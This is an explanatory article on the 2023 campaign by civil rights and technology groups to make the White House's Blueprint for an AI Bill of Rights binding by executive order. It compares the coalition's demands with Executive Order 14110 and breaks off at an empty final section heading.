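# The 2023 civil society campaign to make the AI Bill of Rights binding by executive order

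## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and why it bound no one

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a white paper about protecting people in the United States from harm by automated systems. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published it on 4 October 2022, under President Joe Biden. It contains five principles and a technical companion that gives detailed practices for each. All of it was voluntary. In the summer of 2023, a coalition of civil rights and technology policy groups asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding on the federal government by executive order, a president's written instruction to the executive branch.

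### Origins

OSTP announced the project in October 2021, arguing that the country should "clarify the rights and freedoms we expect data-driven technologies to respect", a line quoted in *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022) by EPIC, a Washington privacy group. A year of panels, public listening sessions and a formal request for information followed. Three officials, Alondra Nelson, Sorelle Friedler and Ami Fields-Meyer, signed the White House's release post of the same title (2022).

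*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces the Blueprint's ideas to 2014, when a coalition of civil rights groups led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights published its Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data. "Big data" was the popular term for much of what people now call AI. The groups wanted fairness in automated decisions, personal control of information and protection from inaccurate data. That year the Obama White House also warned that big data analytics could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in areas such as housing, credit and employment. In 2016 ProPublica found racial bias in the errors of a tool that scored defendants before trial.

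Companies and governments then began to publish their own AI principles, including IBM in 2017, Google in 2018, and more than forty countries through the OECD in 2019. A 2019 review of 84 such documents found that more than half shared the same five themes, which Friedler and Selbst roughly match to the Blueprint's five principles. Friedler helped write the Blueprint, but the two make only a modest claim for its principles, which they say restated a consensus. They say the new part was the companion, which gave instructions for putting the principles into practice.

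### Five principles, and what each meant in practice

The Blueprint covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. "Automated system" includes any software that makes or aids decisions through computation, from a simple scoring formula for benefit claims to a large neural network.

The Blueprint's first principle, "Safe and effective systems," calls for testing before deployment, in conditions as close as possible to real use and with the human operators included. The tester should then compare the results with those of the procedure the system would replace. The system should perform at least as well as people already do, and the developer may decide not to deploy it. As an example of what goes wrong without these practices, OSTP cited a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of hospitals had installed.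 An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore staff out with false alarms.

The second principle concerns algorithmic discrimination, which OSTP defined as unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected classification. It calls for a disparity assessment, in which the organisation measures how the system performs for each group, both before release and during use. The assessment uses several measures, including calibration (whether a given risk score turns out right equally often for each group). If the system disfavours a group, whoever runs it has to document the disparity and justify any continued use. OSTP cited a widely used healthcare algorithm that used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients generally had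 less access to care, less had been spent on them, and the algorithm scored them as less needy than white patients who were just as ill.

Under the "data privacy" principle, an organisation should collect data only for specific, narrow goals and only where strictly necessary. It should set a retention period, justify that period in writing and delete the data as soon as it can. One of the cases behind this principle was a public housing authority that put facial recognition at the entrances to its buildings, and video of residents and visitors went to the local police.

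"Notice and explanation" means people learn of an automated system before or while it affects them, and get an explanation with the decision or soon after. OSTP described an older disabled client who lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The client's lawyer could not find out why until a witness mentioned in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm to determine eligibility.

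The last principle is "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". People should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate, and to reach a person when it fails or when they want to contest its effects. Friedler and Selbst quote the companion's practice for this principle, "timely human consideration and remedy by a fallback and escalation system". OSTP compared this to an automated call centre that still lets a caller dial zero for an operator.

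These practices are specific enough that an auditor could check most of them, but they also leave a good deal to judgement. For example, OSTP set no numerical limit on disparities, and the right to opt out applies only "where appropriate".

### A white paper without legal force

The Blueprint opens with a legal disclaimer in which OSTP described the document as "non-binding" and said it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint changes no statute or regulation, requires no agency to comply and gives nobody a right that a court could enforce against the government. OSTP also acknowledged that some of the protections would need new laws or policies. The practices use "should" almost throughout, where a regulation would use "must".

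The release post shows how the White House expected people to use the Blueprint. Parents could take it to school administrators as a set of questions, and workers could use it to argue for better conditions. Doctors and patients could ask which of its safeguards applied to the systems in their hospital. A school or an employer that declined to answer would have broken no rule.

OSTP loosened even the voluntary expectations for law enforcement and national security. It reasoned that police work requires balancing the principle of notice against the protection of sensitive information, so notice might need adjusting or might not be appropriate at all. National security and defence activities, in which OSTP included some law enforcement and homeland security work, would follow "alternative, compatible safeguards" under existing policies of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies,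 which the Blueprint could inform "where feasible". The companion also allows public consultation on a police system to be limited or confidential, and independent evaluations of government systems to stay unpublished for law enforcement or national security reasons.

Upturn, a technology policy nonprofit that had helped to develop the 2014 principles, objected at once. It said the disclaimer seemed to put law enforcement and national security under "a different, softer set of rules and principles", as quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. That is a fair reading. The point had little legal weight in 2022, since the Blueprint bound no one, including the police. It would matter to anyone who later tried to turn the text into law, because an order that adopted the Blueprint word for word would adopt the exceptions too.

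In 2021 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 national organisations, joined a letter from more than 80 groups urging the White House to put civil rights at the centre of its AI policy. On the day the Blueprint was released, the coalition's president, Maya Wiley, commended the administration for a "major effort". The coalition's statement, *AI Bill of Rights Blueprint Can Protect Individuals from Bias and Discrimination*, included her argument that the outcome would depend on how federal, state and local bodies put the proposals into practice. It did not yet ask for an executive order.

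### What an executive order can bind

According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, the US Constitution does not mention executive orders, but presidents have issued them since George Washington. To have the force of law, an order must rest on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated.

Courts still judge presidential power on a scale that Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order seizing the country's steel mills. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Jackson called the area in between, where Congress has been silent, a "zone of twilight".

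Federal agencies are the easy case for an executive order because they belong to the branch the president runs. The president can order them to test their software before they use it, as far as their statutes allow.

An executive order can bind private companies that sell to the government. The usual basis is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the president set procurement policies that serve "economy" and "efficiency". An order under the act tells agencies to write a term into their contracts, and the contractor must then comply with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* (July 2012), federal contracts came to $541.1 billion in the 2010 fiscal year, and about 22% of American workers had employers subject to such orders.

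Courts have generally upheld these orders where the president could show a reasonable link to economy or efficiency, but in 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers. More recently, Wiley's *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape* described a surge in judicial scrutiny, most visibly in the litigation over the COVID-19 vaccine mandate. President Trump nonetheless used the same act on 26 March 2026 to restrict diversity programmes at contractors, and Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026) still called the act's scope "unsettled".

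To justify an order based on the Blueprint, the government would have had to explain why testing a vendor's product for racial disparities makes procurement more economical or efficient. It could have argued that a system's wrong decisions cost money to correct, but OSTP's own argument had been about rights. Anti-discrimination terms also have a separate, older legal basis, since some orders that imposed them on contractors predate the 1949 act and relied on the president's constitutional authority.

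Federal grantees, often state and local governments, are harder to reach. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court held the order unconstitutional in 2018 because only Congress has the power to spend, and it had not authorised the president to add this condition. An order on AI could therefore do little more than tell agencies to use the conditions that existing statutes permit. This limit matters for the Blueprint because states run many of the systems it describes, including the Medicaid algorithm.

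An executive order also gives the people it protects little basis to sue. A 1961 order barred federal contractors from discriminating by race. When a worker sued under it, alleging that a contractor had fired him because of his race, an appeals court ruled in 1964 that he first had to exhaust the government's own complaints process. Another court held in 1967 that the order gave private parties no right to sue at all. Opponents of an order are better placed to sue, because they can argue that an agency's action under it violates a statute.

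Finally, a later president can revoke an order without asking Congress. Richards gives the example of a rule requiring contractors to post notices telling workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush brought it back in 2001 and Barack Obama removed it in 2009.

### The rules already in place by 2023

Federal agencies already had some duties on AI, and the oldest came from Trump's first term. Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, set nine principles for agencies' use of AI outside national security and defence, which required AI to be accurate, understandable, regularly monitored and accountable, among other things. The order also required each agency to publish an inventory of its AI uses. OSTP reported that by October 2022 agencies had released inventories and were working to bring their systems into line with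 the order or retire them. But a principle such as "accurate, reliable, and effective" does not specify which test an official should run, or what to do when a system fails it.

Congress had told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, to supply that detail. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance, with public input, on mitigating bias and other unintended consequences of government AI. Two years later OMB had still not issued it. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeated the instruction, told OMB to draw on the nine principles of Executive Order 13960, and made the inventories a statutory requirement. A president who told OMB what to put in this guidance would be acting near the top of Jackson's scale, because Congress had already required OMB to issue it.

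OMB issues such guidance as memoranda, which bind only agencies and which a later administration can replace. Friedler and Selbst call these memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn an order's general principles into steps that an agency can take and OMB can check. They are awkward to draft because the same text has to work for software that detects invasive bullfrogs and for software that estimates a veteran's risk of suicide.

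Besides the Blueprint, OMB could draw on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published in January 2023. The framework is a voluntary method for organisations to identify and manage the risks of their AI. Congress had mandated the framework but not the Blueprint. However, the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which matters for civil rights because each organisation decides which risks it cares about and how much of each it will accept. Friedler and Selbst conclude that an organisation with a high tolerance could follow the framework faithfully and do little or nothing. The Blueprint, by contrast, names the harms that call for protection, whatever an organisation's risk tolerance.

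Biden's Executive Order 14091, of 16 February 2023, came closer to the Blueprint's concerns because part of it dealt with preventing algorithmic discrimination, a term it defined. The order as a whole was about racial equity and underserved communities, and continued the work of an order from Biden's first day in office. In May 2023 the White House announced that OMB would publish draft guidance on agencies' use of AI for public comment later that year.

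## What the civil rights coalition asked President Biden to order

### The first call for an order

The campaign for an executive order began at the Center for American Progress (CAP), a progressive think tank in Washington, where Alondra Nelson had become a senior fellow. She had led the Blueprint's development as acting director of OSTP. In a CAP column of 11 April 2023, *AI Is Having a Moment*, Nelson argued that the government could respond to generative AI with existing laws and powers. She wanted legislators and regulators to begin adopting, "without delay", the kinds of practice the Blueprint had collected. The column did not mention an executive order, but two weeks later she was pushing for one, according to Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023).

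By then CAP had a detailed proposal, *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, by its vice president for technology policy, Adam Conner (2023). Conner asked Biden to make every federal agency apply the Blueprint to its own AI. Each agency would send a plan to a new White House council on AI within 90 days and carry it out by 2024. Contractors would only have to assess their AI tools under the NIST framework, and Conner cited the 1949 procurement act as the president's authority for requiring this. Much of the report covered matters that the later joint letters left out, including a national plan for job losses and a study of threats such as "runaway artificial general intelligence".

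### From OMB guidance to an executive order

On 13 June a much larger coalition of 63 groups asked the administration to make the Blueprint binding "through OMB guidance" instead. The Leadership Conference and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, organised the groups' letter, *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*, to the heads of OMB, OSTP and the White House's Domestic Policy Council. The guidance would require the Blueprint's steps for every automated system that the government develops, uses, buys or funds. The groups also wanted agencies to finish work they had promised when the Blueprint came out, such as housing department guidance on the algorithms landlords use to screen tenants. CAP signed, although it had been asking for an executive order since April.

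Seven weeks later, on 3 August, nine groups wrote directly to Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris, on the letterhead of the Center for American Progress (2023). CAP, the Leadership Conference and CDT organised the letter, and were joined by the Data & Society Research Institute, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the NAACP, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and UnidosUS. All but the NAACP had signed in June. They now wanted an executive order, and they wrote that OMB's guidance "alone is not sufficient" to make the Blueprint binding. Under their plan, the president would order agencies to comply, and OMB would then give them detailed instructions for each of the five principles.

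None of the letters explains why the coalition moved from OMB guidance to an executive order. The most likely reason is that the White House had changed its plans. In June the OMB guidance, promised in May, was the obvious place to put binding rules. On 21 July the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said that the administration was "developing an Executive Order", and the nine groups opened their August letter by responding to that announcement. CAP's part in the drafting was probably a second reason. CAP's Conner was the first contact named in August, whereas the June contacts came from the Leadership Conference and CDT, and the August demands included the 90-day plans, White House council and NIST assessments he had proposed.

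An order also suited the groups' aims better than an OMB memorandum, though they did not make this argument, because memoranda bind only agencies and the groups wanted contractors covered too. They also could not judge what OMB's guidance would contain, because OMB (2023) did not publish its draft until November, after Biden had signed the order.

The groups had some reason to think the administration would listen, because Harris had met in July with the heads of the Leadership Conference, CDT, UnidosUS and Upturn, among others. According to the White House (2023), officials and guests agreed on the need for safeguards consistent with the administration's efforts to implement the Blueprint.

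On 5 September the coalition repeated its request with more than 60 signers, in a second letter on the letterhead of the Center for American Progress (2023). About half of them had also signed the June letter, but two of the June signers, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Upturn, did not sign this one. The wording was firmer than in August. The groups said they "would not consider it sufficient to merely include" the Blueprint in OMB's guidance, or to have agencies assess their tools under the NIST framework. Many of the signers were now rejecting as too little roughly what they had asked for in June.

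Two days after the second letter, the Leadership Conference Education Fund (2023), the research and education arm of the Leadership Conference, opened a Center for Civil Rights and Technology. It named Nelson a senior adviser to Maya Wiley, who led both organisations. Nelson then had formal roles at two of the campaign's three organisers. Only organisations signed the letters, and it is not known how far she shaped them. When Biden issued his order on 30 October, she called it "ambitious" in a statement from the Center for American Progress.

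### What the August letter demanded

The nine groups wanted the order to bind "all federal agencies, contractors, and grantees". They reasoned that the federal government is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology, so its rules could shape the market. For contractors, this went well beyond Conner's April proposal for a NIST assessment. A state or local government that bought an automated system with federal grant money would have to ensure it complied, and the August letter specifically included police agencies. The groups did not name a statute authorizing the president to attach such a condition to grants, and courts had blocked Trump's order on sanctuary cities for lack of one.

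They also wanted the order to cover the whole federal government, with no exceptions for police or "the national security community". In the Blueprint itself, OSTP had set looser expectations for both. The groups argued that biased systems in policing and the courts can do severe harm, especially to immigrants and communities of colour, and that state, local and foreign governments would be watching what Washington did. They did not explain how an intelligence agency would notify a person it was watching or publish an assessment of a classified system, though they acknowledged more generally that "details will need to be finalized".

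The strictest demand was that agencies and contractors not deploy any automated system that failed to follow the Blueprint's principles and practices, and that they stop using any such system already in service. "AI systems that are biased are broken", the groups wrote, and the government should use only AI shown to be effective, safe and nondiscriminatory. This put the burden of proof on the agency that wanted the system. The demand was somewhat at odds with the Blueprint, which allows an organisation to document a disparity and justify continued use. An order would have had to settle whether a justified disparity counted as compliance.

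Agencies would have 90 days to send implementation plans to the Executive Office of the President and a year from the order to finish carrying them out. The groups called this timeline "aggressive". By comparison, OMB had not yet issued the AI guidance that Congress required in 2020.

The coalition asked Biden to order agencies to enforce existing civil rights law and to write new regulations where they needed them to meet the Blueprint's goals. This was the only demand that could have reached companies with no federal contract or grant, since an agency with authority over lenders or employers can write rules for them. In September the coalition added antitrust law to the laws it wanted enforced.

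To coordinate the effort, the groups proposed a body such as a White House council on AI, which would work with independent agencies as well as those under the president's direct control. Conner proposed that the Domestic Policy Council, the National Economic Council and OSTP chair it jointly.

The groups wanted the public to be able to check the results, and said the existing inventories of agencies' AI uses "do not go far enough". They asked for extra questions whose answers would let an outsider judge whether a system followed the Blueprint, a format that ordinary people could use, and an annual report on each agency's progress. The September letter did not repeat these requests or the one for a council.

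The groups' last request was for data minimisation, which means collecting only the data that a product or service needs. They said agencies and contractors could immediately adopt standards from the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from the previous Congress, including its limits on collecting sensitive data. They conceded that fully meeting the Blueprint's privacy principle would require a federal law, and asked Biden to support one.

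### What compliance would have involved

The groups worked through one of the five principles, protection from algorithmic discrimination, to show what they meant. Before an agency or contractor funded, bought or used a system, it would have to make sure that:

- the developers had used representative data;
- an independent assessor had evaluated the system and reported the results in plain language;
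- the designers had considered equity from the start, and someone had tested for disparities and reduced them before release, with more testing during use;
- people with disabilities could use the system;
- the agency or contractor had clear internal oversight of it.

The healthcare algorithm that OSTP had cited, which used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need, shows how these steps would work together. Suppose a federal hospital wanted to buy it. Representative data alone would not prevent this flaw, because a dataset can include every group in the right proportion and still measure spending instead of illness. The disparity test would catch it if the tester compared Black and white patients who were equally ill. The developer would then have to choose a better measure of need before the hospital could use the product. After installation, the hospital would keep testing in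 case a change in its patients or records brought the disparity back.

The letter did not specify how large a disparity would disqualify a system or what would make an assessor independent. For the other four principles, the groups asked only that the government develop "similar requirements".

### What other groups and lawmakers added

Three more letters went to the White House between 3 and 8 August. All supported building on the Blueprint, and each also called for something the nine groups had treated briefly or left out.

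The ACLU wrote to Harris on the same day as the nine groups. In *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), the ACLU asked for the Blueprint's protections to apply across the private sector as well as the government. It proposed to do this mainly through existing law, by requiring each agency that enforces civil rights statutes in housing, credit, employment or education to produce a plan for pursuing discriminatory uses of AI. It cited as precedent the Justice Department's settlement with Meta over algorithms that targeted housing advertisements in violation of the Fair Housing Act. It also wanted agencies to use their research powers to find out how companies were using AI, since people cannot challenge a system they do not know about.

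The ACLU gave the fullest account of why police and intelligence agencies should not be exempt. It said police had wrongfully arrested Black men in at least five known cases after faulty facial recognition matches. It also said intelligence agencies and the military were seeking to use AI to decide whom to watch, put on watchlists or target with lethal weapons, while the public knew almost nothing about the safeguards.

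On 7 August Upturn and four other groups sent a more technical letter, *Advancing Anti-Discrimination Testing in an Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). They wanted agencies to encourage or require companies to test systems regularly for discrimination in areas such as lending and hiring, and then to look for less discriminatory versions. They argued that this second step was worthwhile because developers can usually build several models that are equally accurate overall but treat groups differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. A company can therefore often reduce a disparity without making its product less accurate. They also pointed out that many audit proposals do not specify what should happen after an audit finds discrimination.

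They also proposed a technology office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. The government has long sent undercover testers to landlords and lenders to see whether they treat people differently by race, and the new office would develop similar tests for algorithms. These tests need information about race and sex, which companies would have to collect or infer. That conflicts with the coalition's demand for limits on sensitive data, so an order adopting both ideas would have needed an exception for anti-discrimination testing.

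The National Urban League (2023), a civil rights organisation that provides services through 92 local affiliates, wrote on 8 August in support of a binding Blueprint and borrowed the coalition's wording on data limits. Its own concern was that Black communities should share in the economic gains from AI. It wanted Black workers and researchers involved at every stage of AI development, and measures to build skills and businesses in those communities.

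On 11 October, five senators and eleven representatives, all Democrats, wrote to Biden in support of the coalition. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal led the letter (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2023). The lawmakers cited the coalition's September letter and asked Biden to put the Blueprint into the coming order "or subsequent executive orders". They were more specific than the coalition about purchasing, asking that vendors complete an independent assessment of their algorithm's impact before an agency could buy the service. All recipients of federal money would be covered. But on police and national security, they asked only that the principles apply "wherever possible", which would have let agencies argue for exceptions.

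### The Chamber of Commerce's objections

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, had opposed the Blueprint from the start. On the day the Blueprint was released, the Chamber (2022) warned that the country could not "sit on the sidelines" of a global race to develop AI. In February 2023 it filed public records requests to find out who had helped write the document and which businesses they had talked to, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Business Lobby Targets White House AI Ethics Proposal* (2023).

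After the August letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Axios (2023) that binding requirements would be overly burdensome and difficult to enforce without implementation guidance. Jordan Crenshaw, of the Chamber's technology centre, said they "would not be helpful to U.S. competitiveness". Crenshaw also argued that they would contradict the White House, which had presented the Blueprint as non-binding at its launch. On 17 August the Chamber filed new records requests because it suspected that the Blueprint was already influencing government purchasing. In a statement on those requests, it again complained of too little "stakeholder involvement" in the drafting of the Blueprint.

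The coalition did not reply to the Chamber by name, even in September, but it answered most of these points in its letters. The two sides' positions on enforcement were closer than they appeared, since the nine groups had asked OMB for the kind of detailed instructions the Chamber found missing. On burden, the groups argued that an agency that pays for a system has a duty to make sure it works, so testing is part of buying a usable product. Neither side estimated the cost.

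The burden argument is stronger against the September wording, which covered "all AI systems" used by agencies, contractors and grantees. Read literally, that would include software that detects bullfrogs. The Blueprint covers only systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights or access to services, which would presumably have narrowed the September wording. The 16 lawmakers explicitly kept that limit.

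The groups had less to say about competitiveness. Alexandra Givens, the head of CDT, said in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public from Harms* (2023) that rights-respecting use of AI by the government would "serve as a model for the private sector and internationally". Her argument is about influence and does not show that American companies would avoid a disadvantage. The Chamber gave no evidence that they would face one.

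The complaint about a broken promise is weak. A 2022 disclaimer that the Blueprint was not government policy did not stop a president from adopting it as policy later. The White House had also signalled at the launch that the Blueprint would inform further action "where law or policy does not already provide guidance". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's own *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2023) quotes that line.

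Its complaint about consultation was more reasonable. The nine groups had already answered that OSTP spent a year consulting industry along with everyone else. But a company may put less effort into commenting on a voluntary paper than on a rule it will have to obey. A new round of public comment on the binding text would have addressed that, and the June signers had asked for OMB's guidance to include one.

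## How far Executive Order 14110 met the demands

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eight weeks after the coalition's second letter. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Much of it covers subjects the coalition had not raised, such as visas for AI specialists and the patenting of inventions made with AI. Most of the civil rights provisions are in section 7, and the rules for agencies' own use of AI are in section 10.

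### What became of the Blueprint

Biden did not adopt the Blueprint as government policy. In section 2(d) of the order, he listed it among the "important steps that have already been taken" on AI and civil rights, along with the NIST framework and Executive Order 14091. Agencies had to follow the eight new principles in section 2 "as appropriate", rather than the Blueprint's five.

The Blueprint had practical effect only through section 10.1(b)(iv). Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the guidance had to set "required minimum risk-management practices" for uses that affect people's rights or safety. He named six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the NIST framework:

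- consulting the public;
- assessing the quality of the data;
- assessing and reducing algorithmic discrimination and disparate impacts (worse outcomes for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended them);
- giving notice that the agency is using AI;
- monitoring and evaluating the system continuously once it is in use;
- offering human consideration and a remedy to people who receive an adverse decision made using AI.

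The words "where appropriate" come just before this list, so OMB had to require some minimum practices but could leave out one of the six or apply it only to certain systems. For instance, it might have decided that an agency need not consult the public about a fraud-detection tool if the details would help people evade it. A broader qualifier covered all the guidance, which had to meet Biden's specifications only "to the extent appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

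The six practices also cover less than the Blueprint does. They leave out testing before deployment, which is central to the Blueprint's first principle. They include notice and human review, but omit explanation and the right to opt out. An agency using the healthcare algorithm that measured illness by spending, for example, would have to look for the disparity, but would not have to do so before buying the product. Because the list was not exhaustive, OMB was free to add what was missing.

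Biden also told OMB to list specific uses of AI that agencies must presume affect rights or safety. This was narrower than the September letter's demand, which covered "all AI systems". An agency would not have to apply the safeguards to a tool such as a bullfrog detector, but it would have to justify treating a listed use as harmless.

### The demands compared with the text

| Demand | Section of the order | Result |
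|---|---|---|
| Make the Blueprint binding policy | 2(d), 10.1(b)(iv) | Partly met |
| Cover every federal agency | 3(a), 10.1(b) | Partly met |
| Cover contractors | 7.3(a), 10.1(b)(viii), 10.1(d)(ii) | Partly met |
| Cover grantees | 7.2(b) | Not met |
| Make no exception for law enforcement | 7.1(b), 7.2(a), 10.1(b)(iv) | Partly met |
| Make no exception for national security | 10.1(i) | Not met |
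| Bar systems that do not follow the Blueprint | None | Not met |
| Agency plans in 90 days, full implementation in a year | 10.1(b) | Not met |
| Enforce existing law and write new regulations | 5.3(a), 7.1(a), 7.3, 8(a) | Partly met |
| Create a White House coordinating body | 12 | Met |
| Improve the AI inventories and report yearly on each agency | 10.1(b)(ix), 10.1(e) | Partly met |
| Adopt data minimisation standards | 9 | Not met |

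Biden fully met only the demand for a White House council, a demand the coalition had left out of its September letter. The deputy chief of staff for policy chaired the White House AI Council, and the three offices that Conner had proposed as joint chairs all received seats. Independent agencies could take part only if the chair invited them, although the coalition had wanted the council to coordinate their work too.

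### Agencies, police and national security

In section 3(a), Biden excluded independent regulatory agencies from the order's definition of "agency", so OMB's guidance would not govern their own use of AI. Congress has partly shielded these agencies, which include the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, from presidential control. Elsewhere Biden "encouraged" them to act, whereas he would have instructed a cabinet department.

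The guidance also excluded national security systems, a legally defined class of government information systems for intelligence, military and similar uses. Biden left these to a separate national security memorandum that his staff had yet to write. The exception in section 10.1(i) depends on the system, not the agency that runs it, so OMB's rules could still have covered software that the Defense Department used for an ordinary administrative task. But the coalition had asked for no exemption, and the intelligence and military uses that most worried the ACLU were the most likely to be exempt.

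Section 10.1(b)(iv) has no exception for law enforcement, so a federal police agency that used facial recognition would have to follow OMB's minimum practices unless the tool was part of a national security system. For the criminal justice system as a whole, including state and local police, Biden asked only for a report from the attorney general within a year, which would not require any police department to change its practices. The report had to cover sentencing, bail, police surveillance, predictive policing and forensic analysis, among other uses. It had to recommend best practices, including "appropriate use limits", and also identify where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate.

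Section 7.2(a) contained another exception. Biden told agencies to use their civil rights offices to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI in federal programmes and benefits, but the instruction did "not apply to agencies' civil or criminal enforcement authorities". An agency would presumably have had to involve its civil rights office over an algorithm that helped decide who received a benefit, but not over one that helped choose whom to prosecute for benefit fraud. The exception did not limit OMB's minimum practices, which applied separately.

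### Contractors and grantees

The coalition wanted the Blueprint to bind contractors directly, but Biden's order mainly addressed what agencies buy from them. Within 180 days of issuing its guidance, OMB had to develop a way to ensure that agencies' AI contracts followed that guidance. A company selling an eligibility tool to an agency could then expect new contract terms, but the requirement would not affect the software the company used to run its own business.

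The order's drafting was weaker on AI that agencies buy. Under section 10.1(b)(viii), OMB would issue "recommendations" on applying the mandatory practices to purchased AI and on independent evaluation of vendors' claims. "Recommendations" is an odd word to use for applying practices that were mandatory. The better reading is probably that the practices already applied to any government use of AI, bought or built, and that the recommendations would help agencies carry them out with a vendor's product, but a reluctant agency could have argued otherwise.

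The order covered contractors' own use of AI only in hiring. It gave the Labor Department a year to publish guidance for contractors on avoiding discrimination when they use AI to recruit, but it did not require contractors to stop using a biased system.

The order placed no binding conditions on grantees. It gave the Department of Health and Human Services 180 days to publish a plan on the algorithms that states and localities use to run its benefit programmes. The plan was to encourage notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials and appeals to human reviewers. Each of these would have helped the client described in the Blueprint who lost home care paid for by Medicaid without knowing that an algorithm was involved. The Agriculture Department had to issue guidance to the state and local officials who administer its benefits, including on how to audit the logic behind an individual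 decision. Biden did not order either department to withhold money from states that ignored the advice. He may have had little choice unless he could find authority in the statutes behind each programme, because a president's power over grants is limited.

### Enforcement, deadlines and privacy

Biden relied largely on existing law for enforcement. The Justice Department had to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days to discuss how to use their powers against algorithmic discrimination. The ACLU had wanted each enforcement agency to produce a plan. The housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on how existing law applied to tenant screening by landlords and to algorithms that platforms use to target housing advertisements. The June signers had asked for the guidance on tenant screening.

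Biden also encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring the companies they oversee to check their underwriting models for bias, where possible. Upturn had asked for something similar, but it also wanted companies that found a disparity to look for less discriminatory models. On antitrust, Biden told agencies working on AI policy to use their powers to promote competition. Section 7 did not require any agency to write a new regulation.

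The order's timetable was slower than the coalition's. OMB had 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to issue its guidance, two months after the coalition had wanted agencies to submit their plans. Each agency would then have 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer to coordinate its use of AI and manage the risks. Biden set no deadline for putting the minimum practices in place and did not specify what an agency should do with a system that failed to meet them. He left OMB to decide whether agencies must stop using such systems, which was the coalition's strictest demand.

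The order would give the public somewhat more information about how agencies used AI. OMB had to issue yearly instructions for the AI use case inventories and, "as appropriate", expand what agencies reported about managing risks. Its guidance also had to require public reporting on compliance. The coalition had wanted outsiders to be able to check each system against the Blueprint, but Biden did not ask for that. Under Section 13(c), a standard clause, the order also created no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

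The privacy section fell furthest short of the coalition's demands. The groups had wanted agencies to collect only the data they needed. In section 9, Biden told OMB to identify the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers, outside national security, and to evaluate how they handle it. OMB also had 180 days to ask the public how to improve privacy impact assessments. The rest of the section covered research and technical guidelines, including some on differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits what anyone can learn about an individual from information about a group. These steps could have led to limits on collection later, but section 9 imposed none. It also did not mention the federal privacy law that the coalition wanted, although Biden had called for one in his State of the Union addresses, as the Center for American Progress noted in the August letter.

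### The route the coalition had called insufficient

Executive Order 14110 fell short of the standard set by the Center for American Progress and the other September signers. They had said that putting the Blueprint into OMB's guidance would not be enough, and Biden did roughly that, with only part of the Blueprint.

Friedler and Selbst read the text more favourably, writing that the order told OMB to give binding force to "many of the provisions" of the Blueprint. Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to OMB's final memo, so she has an interest in the answer, but the reading has some merit. The president had ordered OMB to make the practices mandatory and had named the Blueprint as a source, which left OMB less freedom than a general request for guidance would have. In August the coalition had itself proposed an order that OMB would implement through detailed instructions.

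"Many" is still a generous description of six qualified practices. Friedler and Selbst also acknowledge that it "was not obvious" OMB would draw so heavily on the Blueprint, because it was told to use other sources too. This supports the coalition's worry, since Biden made it possible for much of the Blueprint to become binding on agencies but left OMB to decide how much.

The three organisers did not publicly hold to their September position after seeing OMB's draft. In comments that December, the Center for American Progress (2023) wrote that the draft put principles from the Blueprint "into effect" for the government's use of AI. CDT (2023) welcomed "key elements" of the Blueprint in the draft's minimum practices, including impact assessments, which were not among the six practices listed in Biden's order. The Leadership Conference (2023) approved of the draft's focus on equity and rights,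 and quoted the August letter in support. All three treated OMB's guidance as a real advance, though groups commenting on a draft have reason to encourage the agency that wrote it.

### Reactions to the order

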